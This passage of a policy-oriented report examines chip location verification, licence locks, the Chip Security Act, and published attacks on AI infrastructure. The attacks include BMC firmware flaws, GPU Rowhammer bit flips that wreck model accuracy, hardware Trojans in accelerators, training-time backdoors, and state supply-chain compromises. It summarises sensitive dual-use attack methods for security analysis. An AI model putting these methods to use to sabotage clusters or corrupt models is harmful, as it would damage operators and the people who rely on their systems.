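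The signature prevents another computer from answering in the chip's place. But if someone extracts the private key, a computer in Malaysia could reply while the chip works in China. No delay check can locate a chip that never replies. Locating a machine by its internet address is much weaker. Lopez, Prasad and Addepalli (2026), in *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, a draft internet specification, call that method easy to fool with a VPN or proxy, which relays traffic through a different address.

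### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, which carried the Reuters report, an Nvidia official compared the software's accuracy to that of other internet-based services. That could mean it identifies the right city or only the right country. When Nvidia announced the software, it emphasised the monitoring of power use, temperature and faults. The company described the software as opt-in and denied that its GPUs contained tracking hardware or kill switches.

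The service became generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs on each server, and enrols it with a code from Nvidia. According to Nvidia's *Inventory*, a page of the product manual, the server should then appear in the customer's online dashboard within about five minutes. The agent reports to Nvidia's cloud service how busy and hot the GPUs are, how much power they draw, and what errors occur in their memory and connections. It also reports details such as driver and operating system versions. Nvidia also gathers anonymous data on faults across all its customers to predict failures better.

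Fleet Intelligence checks attestation reports daily for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs to confirm that each GPU is genuine and runs known firmware. It does not offer this check for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. For those chips, Nvidia has to rely more on reports from software on the customer's own server.

The manual also describes grouping servers by "compute zone", which can correspond to a physical site. The customer's agent supplies this label, so a dishonest operator could enter a false one. A delay check would be stronger evidence of location, but neither the May release nor the manual's account of these labels describes one.

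Fleet Intelligence has no documented means of disabling a GPU. Nvidia says the agent is read-only and cannot change how GPUs are configured or how they operate. Customers can inspect its source code, and *Fleet Intelligence Agent* says they can run it offline and save the data to local files. A future version could still pose a risk, because the commands in Nvidia's *Usage* run with administrator rights, which usually let a program change almost anything on a server. An operator who installs new versions without checking them is therefore trusting Nvidia with that level of access.

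On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, software that it said would let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for American export audits. Nvidia did not explain how the software would establish location. At the time, the service covered just over 100,000 data centre GPUs, a small share of the millions that Nvidia sells. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the requirement was part of a wider compliance programme, announced the day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress.

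Customers have a commercial reason to adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software. In November, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that an executive at an American reseller with a Malaysian office said the reseller would adopt the software if it helped its customers get licences.

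This is close to the surveillance effect that Farrell and Newman describe. Chinese AI companies rent computing power in foreign data centres, and a sudden rise in activity across thousands of GPUs could reveal that one of these companies is training a large model. That would ease the visibility problem Arnold raises, although the data would not show what the model could do. Fault records could also help a saboteur imitate ordinary failures. But the new requirement does not reveal activity in clusters that Chinese companies run in China.

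### Chips that need a renewed licence

An expiring licence would give a supplier far more power than monitoring does. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a security module on AI chips that could enforce export rules. The module could, for example, check an operating licence that a vendor or regulator has to renew. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, considers a version called offline licensing. It also describes a "fixed set" of chips that could exchange data at high speed only with one another, which would make it harder to combine small purchases into a large cluster.

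In offline licensing, a regulator signs a file that names a chip and allows it a certain amount of use. The operator loads the file, and the chip checks that the signature is valid and that the file names it before starting work. The chip then counts down the allowance and stops or slows when it runs out. This works without a permanent internet connection, but the chip needs a counter that its owner cannot reset and must reject older firmware that lacks the licence check.

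James Petrie, a researcher on AI hardware, argued in 2024 that a firmware update could add a basic form of expiring licence to existing chips, and that public documents suggest Nvidia's H100 has the necessary security features. If so, a vendor that holds the signing key may already have most of what it needs to impose them. It would still have to persuade operators to install the update, and Petrie accepted that physical attacks on the hardware could defeat the design.

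Petrie and colleagues later proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A separate processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure would monitor the accelerator and enforce agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs. The design would be open source so that rivals could inspect it. Several governments could share control of rule changes, so that no government could switch off the others' chips on its own. But each government would still have to check that the factory had built the published design and added nothing else.

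The main security objection is that attackers could target a control built into every chip. Someone who stole the licensing key could issue unlimited licences. If licences could also be cancelled remotely, the thief might be able to shut down chips in many countries at once. Nvidia made a similar argument in August 2025, saying that kill switches would give hackers a way into its products (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The company has a commercial interest in avoiding such controls, but the danger is real. The distributed circuits in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* would make licence checks harder to remove but would not help if someone stole the key.

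An attacker could also do harm without the key, by blocking the service that issues licences. If each licence lasts 30 days, expiry dates are spread evenly, and operators renew at the last moment, a week-long block would stop about 23% of the chips (7 divided by 30). Longer licences would reduce this danger, but smuggled chips would also run for longer before stopping.

A licence lock would avoid the cyber commitment problem, because a government could openly threaten to refuse renewals. Checkpoints would not help an operator much if all its replacement chips needed licences from the same authority. But buyers would know about the lock in advance, so China would have a strong reason to refuse such chips, or to use them only until it could make enough of its own.

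### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, planned a bill that would have directed regulators to write rules for locating exported AI chips and preventing unlicensed chips from starting up. Reuters described a location check based on how long a signal takes to reach a secure server. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, supported tracking and said the technology already existed.

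The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced that month with Foster as a cosponsor, concentrates on detecting smuggling. In June, the Michigan Republican Huizenga (2026) offered the most detailed recent version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data centre chips exported to or moved within foreign countries. The term covers on-site inspections, statements from a trusted company that it still controls its chips, and "ping-based" location checks like those described above. The Commerce Department could also accept other methods and set different requirements for different regions and companies. The bill does not cover ordinary CPUs, network switch chips, or chips in the United States.

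| Time after the bill becomes law | What the Commerce Department would do |
|---|---|
| Within 210 days | Report to Congress on possible mechanisms |
| Within 270 days | Propose rules |
| Within one year | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism on exported chips |
| Within two years, then annually for three years | Study possible enhancements |
| Within two years of completing a study | Decide whether to require enhanced mechanisms |

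The bill does not order the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, but it does not expressly forbid the department from choosing to require one. Supporters say the bill excludes a kill switch. The relevant clause states that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing restricts where a device works). The bill also leaves the department's other export enforcement powers in place.

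Critics point to the later studies, which would have to examine methods of preventing tampering and "unauthorized use", a phrase broad enough to include a licence lock. Commerce could then require enhanced mechanisms. But the studies would also have to assess any loss of performance and any new vulnerabilities, and Commerce would have to prioritise reducing cybersecurity risks. The June text could therefore be read as allowing Commerce to require a licence lock one day, but it is weak evidence that the government plans to do so.

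The bill's effect on what information the department could collect is much clearer. The department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and could require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the details. This would give it the legal power over suppliers that the surveillance effect requires. The bill describes ping-based checks that run in software or firmware. It does not direct the department to order location checks that need physical changes to hardware but, as with kill switches, it does not expressly forbid them.

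In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster supports the bill and had nothing in writing, so this account would be weak evidence on its own, but Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence later that month makes it more credible.

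Inspections have weaknesses too. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Laiba Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, objects that the "periodic" audits in the version a House committee passed in March need not be random, so a company could prepare for them. The June amendment kept the word "periodic".

### The December 2026 defence bill

By July 2026, lawmakers were trying to add the Chip Security Act and two other export measures to Congress's annual defence bill. China denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for the measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

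*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two other measures in the defence bill, and that Scott's was the last approval needed. The other measures are the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking machines. As of 4 December, Congress had not yet released the final bill, so the wording of the Chip Security Act could still differ from the June amendment.

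The package would give the United States more information about chips outside China while reducing the number of new American chips inside it, though some would still arrive illegally. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Their buyers have strong reasons to avoid Fleet Intelligence and block location checks. American officials might learn that a chip had disappeared from a data centre in Malaysia, but not necessarily where it had gone, and they would have no documented way to switch it off.

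## What laboratories have shown about firmware in servers, network cards and GPUs

A saboteur could use undocumented weaknesses as well as documented controls. Researchers have taken over servers through their BMCs, ruined AI models by disturbing GPU memory, and designed accelerators with hidden circuits that make a model fail.

### Management controllers

In March 2025, the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's BMC firmware that lets attackers take over servers without logging in. An attacker needs either a network connection to the BMC's management interface or control of the server's operating system, which can reach the BMC from inside the machine. According to Daily Security Review's *Critical MegaRAC Bug Lets Attackers Hijack and Brick Servers*, the attacker can then tamper with the server's firmware or make parts of the motherboard unusable.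 A checkpoint would preserve the training run's progress, but the motherboard would still be damaged.

CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June. It was the first BMC flaw listed there, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. NIST's record, *CVE-2024-54085*, gives 16 July as the deadline to apply the vendor's remedy or, if there was none, stop using the product. CISA did not identify the attackers or their targets in its alert.

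More than a dozen server vendors use AMI's BMC firmware, so an operator who buys from three brands to avoid depending on one may still have the same flaw in all three. Repairs are slow because each brand has to build AMI's fix into its own firmware before its customers can install it. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* reports that the new flaw resembles one of two that Eclypsium disclosed in 2023, when the company warned that millions of devices were at risk. A state that finds a flaw in shared firmware can use it to break into many of a rival's servers. But the state's own data centres may run the same firmware, and they stay exposed for as long as it keeps the flaw secret.

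In January 2025, the American server maker Supermicro patched three flaws in how its BMCs validate new firmware. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) reported that researchers at the security company Binarly then found a way around one of the patches, as well as a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. In January 2026, *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) described a third round of flaws, after an incomplete fix for the second. The attackers in these demonstrations exploited mistakes in how the BMC decides which parts of a file the signature has to cover, so they did not need Supermicro's private key.

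An attacker using the latest flaw has to trick the BMC's administrator into installing the altered firmware, according to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*. The attacker then has complete control of the BMC and a way into the server's operating system. The altered firmware remains after the BMC restarts. It should also remain after the operating system is reinstalled, because the BMC keeps its firmware on a separate chip.

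The Hacker News (2025) rates the two September 2025 flaws as medium severity, at 6.6 and 6.4 out of 10, whereas the AMI flaw scored the maximum. The medium scores suit a company worried about outside hackers, but they understate the danger from a supplier. Resellers and service contractors often supply the files that the administrator installs, and such a flaw could let them alter those files without the vendor's key. There is no sign that anyone has done so, and GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, recorded no known exploitation of one of the September flaws.

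### Network cards and switches

In 2010, Loïc Duflot and Yves-Alexis Perez of the French government's cybersecurity agency took control of a Broadcom network card by sending it traffic that exploited a flaw in its remote management function. From the card, they could reach the computer's memory. A firmware update fixed the flaw, but the demonstration showed that an attacker can enter a computer through its network card even when the operating system has no flaw.

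There is little public research on the firmware of current data-centre cards or of data-processing units (DPUs), which are network cards powerful enough to run their own operating system. This may only mean that few outsiders have looked, so it is not evidence that these devices are secure.

More is public about Nvidia's switch software. In August 2026, Nvidia fixed two high-severity flaws in Cumulus Linux, a switch operating system, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026). One lets a user gain unauthorised rights. The other lets an attacker run code on the switch through a fault in how it handles link information from neighbouring devices, so the attacker would probably need to control a machine connected to the switch. The same update covered the switch software for Nvidia's GB300 racks. A week later, the Canadian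 Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) reported flaws in Unified Fabric Manager, which operators use to run a whole cluster network.

Someone who controlled a switch could slow a training run by dropping or delaying traffic, and control of the network manager might extend that to the entire cluster. But the notices describe flaws and updates, not an attack on a working cluster.

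### Bit flips in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in tightly packed rows. If a program opens one row thousands of times in quick succession, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows until some of their bits change value, an effect called Rowhammer. The program can damage this data without permission to read or write it.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first such bit flips on an Nvidia graphics card, the A6000 workstation GPU. They assumed that error correction was off and that the attacker had an ordinary user's rights and shared the GPU with the victim, as can happen when a cloud provider divides a GPU's time among customers. They found eight bits they could flip in the four memory banks they tested.

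One flip can be enough because of the way computers store numbers. Many AI models keep each weight as a 16-bit number, whose size is normally

2^(*E* − 15) × (1 + *F*/1024)

where *E* is a five-bit exponent and *F* a ten-bit fraction. Changing the top bit of *E* from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311 and swamps the rest of the calculation. The flips that landed in *F* changed a weight by at most about 6% and had almost no effect on accuracy.

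Lin and colleagues tested five image-recognition models, whose accuracy started between 57% and 80%. Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight reduced each model's accuracy to roughly 0.1% or less in the worst of 50 attempts. The attacker needed repeated attempts because they could not choose which weight would land on the memory bit that was prone to flipping. The 50 attempts per model took about half an hour, but on average eight were enough to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy.

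A few bit flips can also damage language models. *BitFlipScope* (2025) describes an attack in which three flips cut the score of a compressed version of Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, from 67.3% to 0%. In *Asking Forever* (2026), 25 flips made two small language models prolong their conversations, which raises the cost of running them. In both attacks, the attacker first searches for the model's most sensitive bits and so has to know the weights, which a rival developer would try to keep secret. The damage in *Asking Forever* lasts only until the operator reloads the model from storage.

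Nvidia responded to GPUHammer by advising users to enable error-correcting memory (ECC). On the A6000, ECC appears to store 8 check bits with every 128 bits of data, which lets the GPU repair one wrong bit and detect two. In the Toronto team's tests, it stopped the attack but slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. Nvidia gave the same advice for data-centre GPUs, including the H20 and H800 it made for the Chinese market, according to ITdaily's *Nvidia GPUs Vulnerable to Bitflip Attack; Enabling ECC Helps*. Newer Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that have ECC inside the memory chips switch it on automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

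### From damaged data to control of the server

Schneier reported in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that in 2026 two teams, working independently, used the same kind of bit flips on Nvidia cards to gain full control of the host server's memory and take over the whole machine. Their attacks worked only with the IOMMU off. The IOMMU limits which areas of a server's main memory a device such as a GPU can access.

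Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, got past the IOMMU as well. Starting again as an ordinary user of an A6000 without ECC, they flipped bits in the tables that record which program owns which part of GPU memory, which let them read and write all of that memory. By altering one instruction in Nvidia's mathematics library, they reduced the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to zero. An operator who checked the models' weights would have found nothing wrong. The team also gained administrator control of the server, because Nvidia's driver trusts certain data that the GPU writes.

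That last step matters for supplier sabotage because firmware inside the GPU helps manage its memory and communicates with the same driver. Hostile firmware could probably exploit this trust without bit flips. None of these teams replaced the GPU's firmware, which would require Nvidia's signing key or a mistake in the signature check like those in Supermicro's BMCs.

Ordinary driver flaws are another route. In May 2026, Nvidia disclosed a driver flaw rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, which an attacker can use only from within the machine. A company asked in *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on Nvidia's support forum, whether servers on a financial customer's isolated network needed the patch. Dell, which made the servers, had referred the company to Nvidia, although the company had no Nvidia support licence. Operators of isolated networks are protected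 from many attackers but still depend on the vendor to explain and repair its software.

Researchers soon overcame ECC too. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, disturbed memory more intensely and, with ECC off, produced 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPU models, compared with 758 in the best earlier attack. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall within the same 128 bits, and ECC cannot repair them.

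On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused an average of one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it, and the GPU permanently retires the affected row of memory. After nine such errors in one bank, the GPU reports itself as defective, and reinstalling software would not undo that.

Three flips together can be worse, because ECC may "repair" them into another wrong value without raising an error. The team found one exploitable case of this silent data corruption on its ECC-protected A6000 and used it to take control of the host server. Finding suitable weak spots on the card took four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes.

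Nvidia responded in August 2026 with advice but no complete fix. According to a summary by OSG (2026), an American network that shares computing power for research, operators should combine ECC with the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and review which users share a GPU. A driver update alone does not fully solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory hardware.

The accelerators in large AI clusters have so far resisted these attacks. They use stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of the graphics memory in workstation cards. *GPUHammer* found no bit flips on an A100, and *GPUThor* found none on an A30, both of which use HBM. A better attack may still work. In bench tests on four HBM2 chips, *ColumnDisturb* (2025) found that a related kind of disturbance caused 1.6 to 2.4 times as many bit flips as leaving the memory idle. But the tests suspended normal memory refresh for one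 to four seconds, while a working GPU refreshes every row within a few hundredths of a second.

A cluster that trains one developer's model also has no outside users sharing its GPUs, so an attacker would first have to get a program onto them, perhaps inside a software package that the developer installs. The bit-flip studies are therefore better evidence of how little corruption it takes to ruin a finished model than of how a foreign state would gain access to the cluster.

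### Hidden circuits in accelerators

A hardware Trojan is an implant in a chip's circuit, with a trigger that waits for some condition and a payload that does the damage. In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) altered a few of a neural network's neurons in hardware so that the network misread one chosen image but behaved normally on test data.

Later work moved to commercial accelerators. *Evil from Within* (2023) placed a Trojan in a design from the American company Xilinx. The Trojan replaced a few of the model's parameters inside the accelerator, so the stored copy remained clean. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) attacked an accelerator for spiking networks, a less common kind whose neurons communicate in pulses.

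*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the Trojan circuit by splitting the work between hardware and model. The attack adjusts up to three of the model's neurons to respond strongly to a particular mark in an image. The circuit only has to monitor those neurons and change the model's answer when they respond. On clean hardware, the altered model classifies even marked images correctly, so tests of the model alone don't detect the attack.

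*FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026), the most recent study, demonstrates an attack that requires no access to a chip factory. The attack alters FINN, an open-source program that turns a trained model into a circuit design, so that it adds an extra circuit to the design. This circuit counts the model's answers and starts to falsify them when the count reaches a set number. FINN's own check missed the change because it tests the design on a single input and then resets it, so the count never gets high enough. The accelerator's speed hardly changed.

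| Study | Size of the change | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clements and Lao | 0.03% of the neurons in one layer | A chosen image | The model gives that image a label of the attacker's choice |
| *Evil from Within* | 0.24% more circuitry, according to Ahmed and colleagues | Selected parameters passing through the loading circuit | The model misclassifies images |
| *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* | 0.028% more power | A pattern in the input | Accuracy falls from 85% to 25% |
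| Amgain and colleagues | As little as 0.01% more area and power | A mark in the image, such as a red square | The attack succeeds every time on three sets of test images |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Up to 6.7% more logic cells and 7.5% more storage cells | A count of answers given | Accuracy falls from 93% to 10% on one model and from 84% to 10% on another |

With ten possible labels, 10% accuracy is no better than guessing. The small percentages in the table may overstate how much of a large chip would change, since a trigger circuit of fixed size takes up a smaller share of a bigger design. That would make the change even harder to detect by inspection.

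But none of the five studies attacked a data-centre GPU, and Amgain and colleagues explicitly excluded GPUs. The experiments used small image or pattern classifiers, and several ran on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner can rewrite. The owner could therefore remove the Trojan from an FPGA by loading a clean design. In an ordinary accelerator the circuit is permanent, so the only remedies are to avoid the trigger or replace the chip. The studies also assume that the attacker has access to the design or manufacturing process. An accelerator's vendor already has that access, and its foundry has it to a lesser degree, but a foreign intelligence service would have to recruit or coerce one of them.

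### Attacks during training

Almost all of this work targets inference, the use of a finished model, but a few studies target training. In *FooBaR* (2021), Breier, Hou and colleagues caused faults in a network's calculations while it was learning. These left a backdoor in the finished network, so the attacker could make it misclassify specially constructed images without disturbing the hardware again. *DeepBaR* (2024) reached a similar result by tampering with the processor's instructions during training. It also mentions other work that used Rowhammer for the same purpose.

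Corruption of this kind lasts longer than a bit flip in a finished model. The fault has already shaped the weights, so its effects carry over to every later checkpoint and every copy of the model, including copies that run on clean hardware. Reinstalling the original machine's firmware would not repair the weights.

But these studies planted backdoors in image classifiers, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind sabotage that makes a rival's large language model turn out worse than expected. A large training run lasts for weeks on thousands of accelerators, and its engineers monitor progress and can return to an earlier checkpoint. They would probably notice a bit flip that multiplies a weight by 65,536. A saboteur would need errors small enough to escape notice and persistent enough to matter, and none of these experiments tested such errors on a large cluster.

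### From the laboratory to a chosen cluster

The researchers chose their own machines and often their own settings, whereas a saboteur has to reach a cluster that someone else selected and guards. Weak memory cells differ from one card to the next, so a saboteur would have to repeat GPUThor's four-day search on each target GPU. A Trojan in a chip's design, by contrast, goes into every copy, including those the vendor sells to its own government and allies, so its trigger must activate only for the targeted customers.

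Whether altered firmware would survive server updates is just as uncertain. None of these experiments followed it through months of maintenance on a working cluster. Flaws in Supermicro's firmware checks outlasted two rounds of patches, but that doesn't show that an implant would stay in place while the operator updates its servers. Software changes can also disable a malicious circuit built permanently into a chip. The HAMLOCK Trojan, for example, needs a model with specially adjusted neurons, and AI developers replace their models often.

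Timing the sabotage is harder still. Ahmed and colleagues set their counter to five for the experiment. Their faster accelerator classified about 738,000 images a second, so a saboteur who wanted a month's delay would have to set the counter to 1.9 trillion, which needs only 41 bits of storage. If the owner used the accelerator half as much as expected, the Trojan would act after two months instead of one. A trigger that waits for a special input gives better control, but someone has to get that input into the cluster, and a remote signal needs a network connection that a careful operator would block. A fixed count also prevents the saboteur from choosing when to strike, and Axelrod and Iliev's model depends on that choice.

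## Confirmed state compromises of software updates and remote management

To attack hardware, an intelligence service first has to get the access that laboratory researchers already have. Since 2017, state hackers have repeatedly got it by hijacking a supplier's updates or the network it uses to manage customers' equipment. None of the cases below involved an AI cluster. In each, outsiders broke into a supplier's systems or products, and nothing in the investigations suggests that the supplier helped.

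### Spying through signed updates

The American company SolarWinds makes Orion, a program for managing computer networks. *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, says US government agencies use the company's software widely. In October 2019, hackers first tested whether they could add code to Orion. They had already been inside SolarWinds for at least nine months, according to the company's *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*. SolarWinds could not establish how they got in, but thought the most likely ways were an unknown flaw in another firm's product, password guessing and a deceptive email.

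The hackers planted a tool in the automated system that turns Orion's source code into a finished product, and the tool inserted a backdoor called SUNBURST into each new version. They left the source code itself alone, and a programmer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the finished product, so the signature was genuine.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the altered versions, which SolarWinds released between March and June 2020. The company later estimated that the hackers had broken into fewer than 100 of these customers. Some customers never installed the download. Others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the hackers for instructions. Among the rest, internet address records suggested that very few servers had communicated with the hackers. SolarWinds had a commercial interest in a low figure, but said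 US government estimates were consistent with its own.

The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2021), published in April, attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, and American intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in this. The White House called the campaign espionage. It added that the SVR could also have disrupted more than 16,000 computer systems, but there is no sign that the SVR tried.

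The Taiwanese computer maker ASUS lost control of an even larger channel. Its Live Update program came with most new ASUS computers and automatically updated their start-up firmware, drivers and applications. From at least June to November 2018, ASUS's own servers distributed altered copies of the program with valid ASUS signatures. The Russian security company Kaspersky discovered this in January 2019.

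Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) offers two explanations for the signatures. The hackers either copied ASUS's signing certificates or used an ASUS computer that had them installed. They never used a stricter kind of certificate that ASUS also had, probably because it requires special signing hardware that they could not reach. An accelerator vendor that keeps its private key in such hardware should therefore be harder to impersonate. But a vendor may be slow to retire a compromised certificate. The two that the hackers used had signed at least 3,000 legitimate files, which made them hard to revoke, and ASUS was still signing new software with one of them a month after Kaspersky's warning.

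Kaspersky found the backdoor on more than 57,000 of its customers' machines and estimated the worldwide total at over a million, while CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019) gives roughly 500,000. The hackers targeted only about 600 of these computers. Each copy of the backdoor carried a list of MAC addresses, which identify individual network adapters. If the computer had a listed address, the backdoor downloaded a second program, and otherwise it stayed inactive. Some addresses were not unique. One belonged to a virtual adapter that VMware's software creates on every machine that runs it, so the hackers also required a match with the computer's physical network card.

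The ASUS case probably belongs with spying, but mainly because it resembles earlier operations, since Kaspersky did not learn who the targets were or what the hackers wanted from them. Its attribution is also less certain than that of SolarWinds. Kaspersky described the attack as "probably" linked to a hacking group called BARIUM, while SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns of Exploited Flaw in Asus Update Tool* describes the hackers as Chinese and state-sponsored. The compromise itself is not in doubt. ASUS registered it in a public vulnerability database in December 2025, citing "unauthorized modifications introduced through a supply chain compromise", according to the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-59374* (2025).

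### An implant that outlasted its patch

State hackers can also break into a device directly and keep their access after the supplier patches it. In April 2026, CISA (2026) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described FIRESTARTER, an implant for Cisco firewalls, which filter the traffic entering and leaving a network. The hackers got in through two flaws in the firewalls' software, so they did not need Cisco's update system. CISA confirmed the implant at one unnamed federal agency.

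The hackers installed the FIRESTARTER implant on the agency's Cisco firewall before 25 September 2025, according to The Record's *CISA* (2026). The agency then applied Cisco's patches, which closed the two flaws but left the implant in place. The hackers used the implant to return in March 2026. They also had a second tool that exposed the firewall's administrator passwords and private keys.

FIRESTARTER reinstalls itself while the firewall is shutting down, so it survives a normal restart but not a sudden loss of power. Cisco (2026) still advised customers to erase the device and reinstall its software, because unplugging it can corrupt the disk. It also advised them to replace every password and key stored on the device.

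Laboratory work on servers has not shown whether an implant would survive months of maintenance. The FIRESTARTER implant survived about six months of it on a firewall. However, a firewall is a simpler case than an accelerator, and hackers who had to get in through a flaw may face stronger defences elsewhere. A related implant, RayInitiator, hides in a firewall's start-up code, but the NCSC has seen it only on Cisco models without secure boot, which checks signatures as a device starts.

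CISA did not say which country was responsible. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, attributes FIRESTARTER to the hackers behind ArcaneDoor, a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Talos uncovered in 2024. CyberScoop's *US, UK agencies warn hackers were hiding on Cisco firewalls* reports that the security company Censys found signs that ArcaneDoor came from China.

American and Canadian agencies were more direct about another recent case. Their joint December report, CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), attributes the BRICKSTORM malware to Chinese state hackers, who used it to keep long-term access to victims' systems. This is further evidence that states value lasting access, but not that they have begun using it to destroy equipment.

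### Destroying data and equipment

In June 2017, Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, spread destructive malware through updates to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that businesses used to send tax information to their government. According to Lawfare, the hackers redirected M.E.Doc's regular update checks to a server they controlled in France. Computers running the program then received NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but encrypted files in a way that even its authors could not have reversed.

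NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine but spread between networks around the world (ASIS International, *U.S. Charges Russian Hackers in Most Destructive Cyberattack in History*). The number of computers it damaged therefore did not depend on how many customers M.E.Doc had, and no reliable public count exists of the computers that received it through the update. Three victims together lost nearly $1 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). One of them, the Pennsylvania hospital group Heritage Valley, lost critical systems, including those for surgery and radiology, for about a week and administrative systems for almost a month.

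The US Department of Justice charged six officers of GRU Unit 74455 over NotPetya and other attacks. No court has tested the charges, but the European Union had already sanctioned the unit in July 2020, according to CERT-EU (2020).

On 24 February 2022, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the KA-SAT network of the American satellite company Viasat without altering a software update. They entered through a badly configured VPN appliance, which lets staff connect to a private network from outside. They then moved to the part of the network that Viasat used to manage customers' equipment, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview*. From there they sent many modems legitimate management commands that overwrote essential data in the modems' memory.

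The KA-SAT attack disconnected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, according to BTW Media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency*. Britain, the EU and the United States blamed Russia. Viasat never published its logs or other detailed evidence, but Reversemode's independent *Viasat incident* (2022) supports its account. It compared the memory of a disabled modem with that of a working one and found the destructive pattern that Viasat had described.

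Viasat worked out within 36 hours that something had overwritten the modems' memory, according to DEF CON's *Defending KA-SAT*, a summary of the company's conference talk. Repairs took much longer. A factory update could restore a modem, but Viasat and its supplier found replacement faster and shipped nearly 30,000 new modems to distributors, according to iTnews' *Misconfigured VPN behind destructive Viasat attack*. Other attacks on the network continued for weeks.

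The Viasat attack may be the most instructive of these cases for AI clusters, because they also have management networks that reach thousands of similar devices. An intruder on such a network could use the BMCs to switch off servers or reinstall their operating systems, using only commands that the BMCs are designed to accept. Signed updates would not prevent this, because the intruder would not need to change any firmware.

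### CrowdStrike, an accident

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by sending a faulty configuration file to Falcon, its program that watches computers for signs of attack. Falcon received the file automatically, and CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The crashed computers made up less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike outage underscores software testing dilemmas* (2024).

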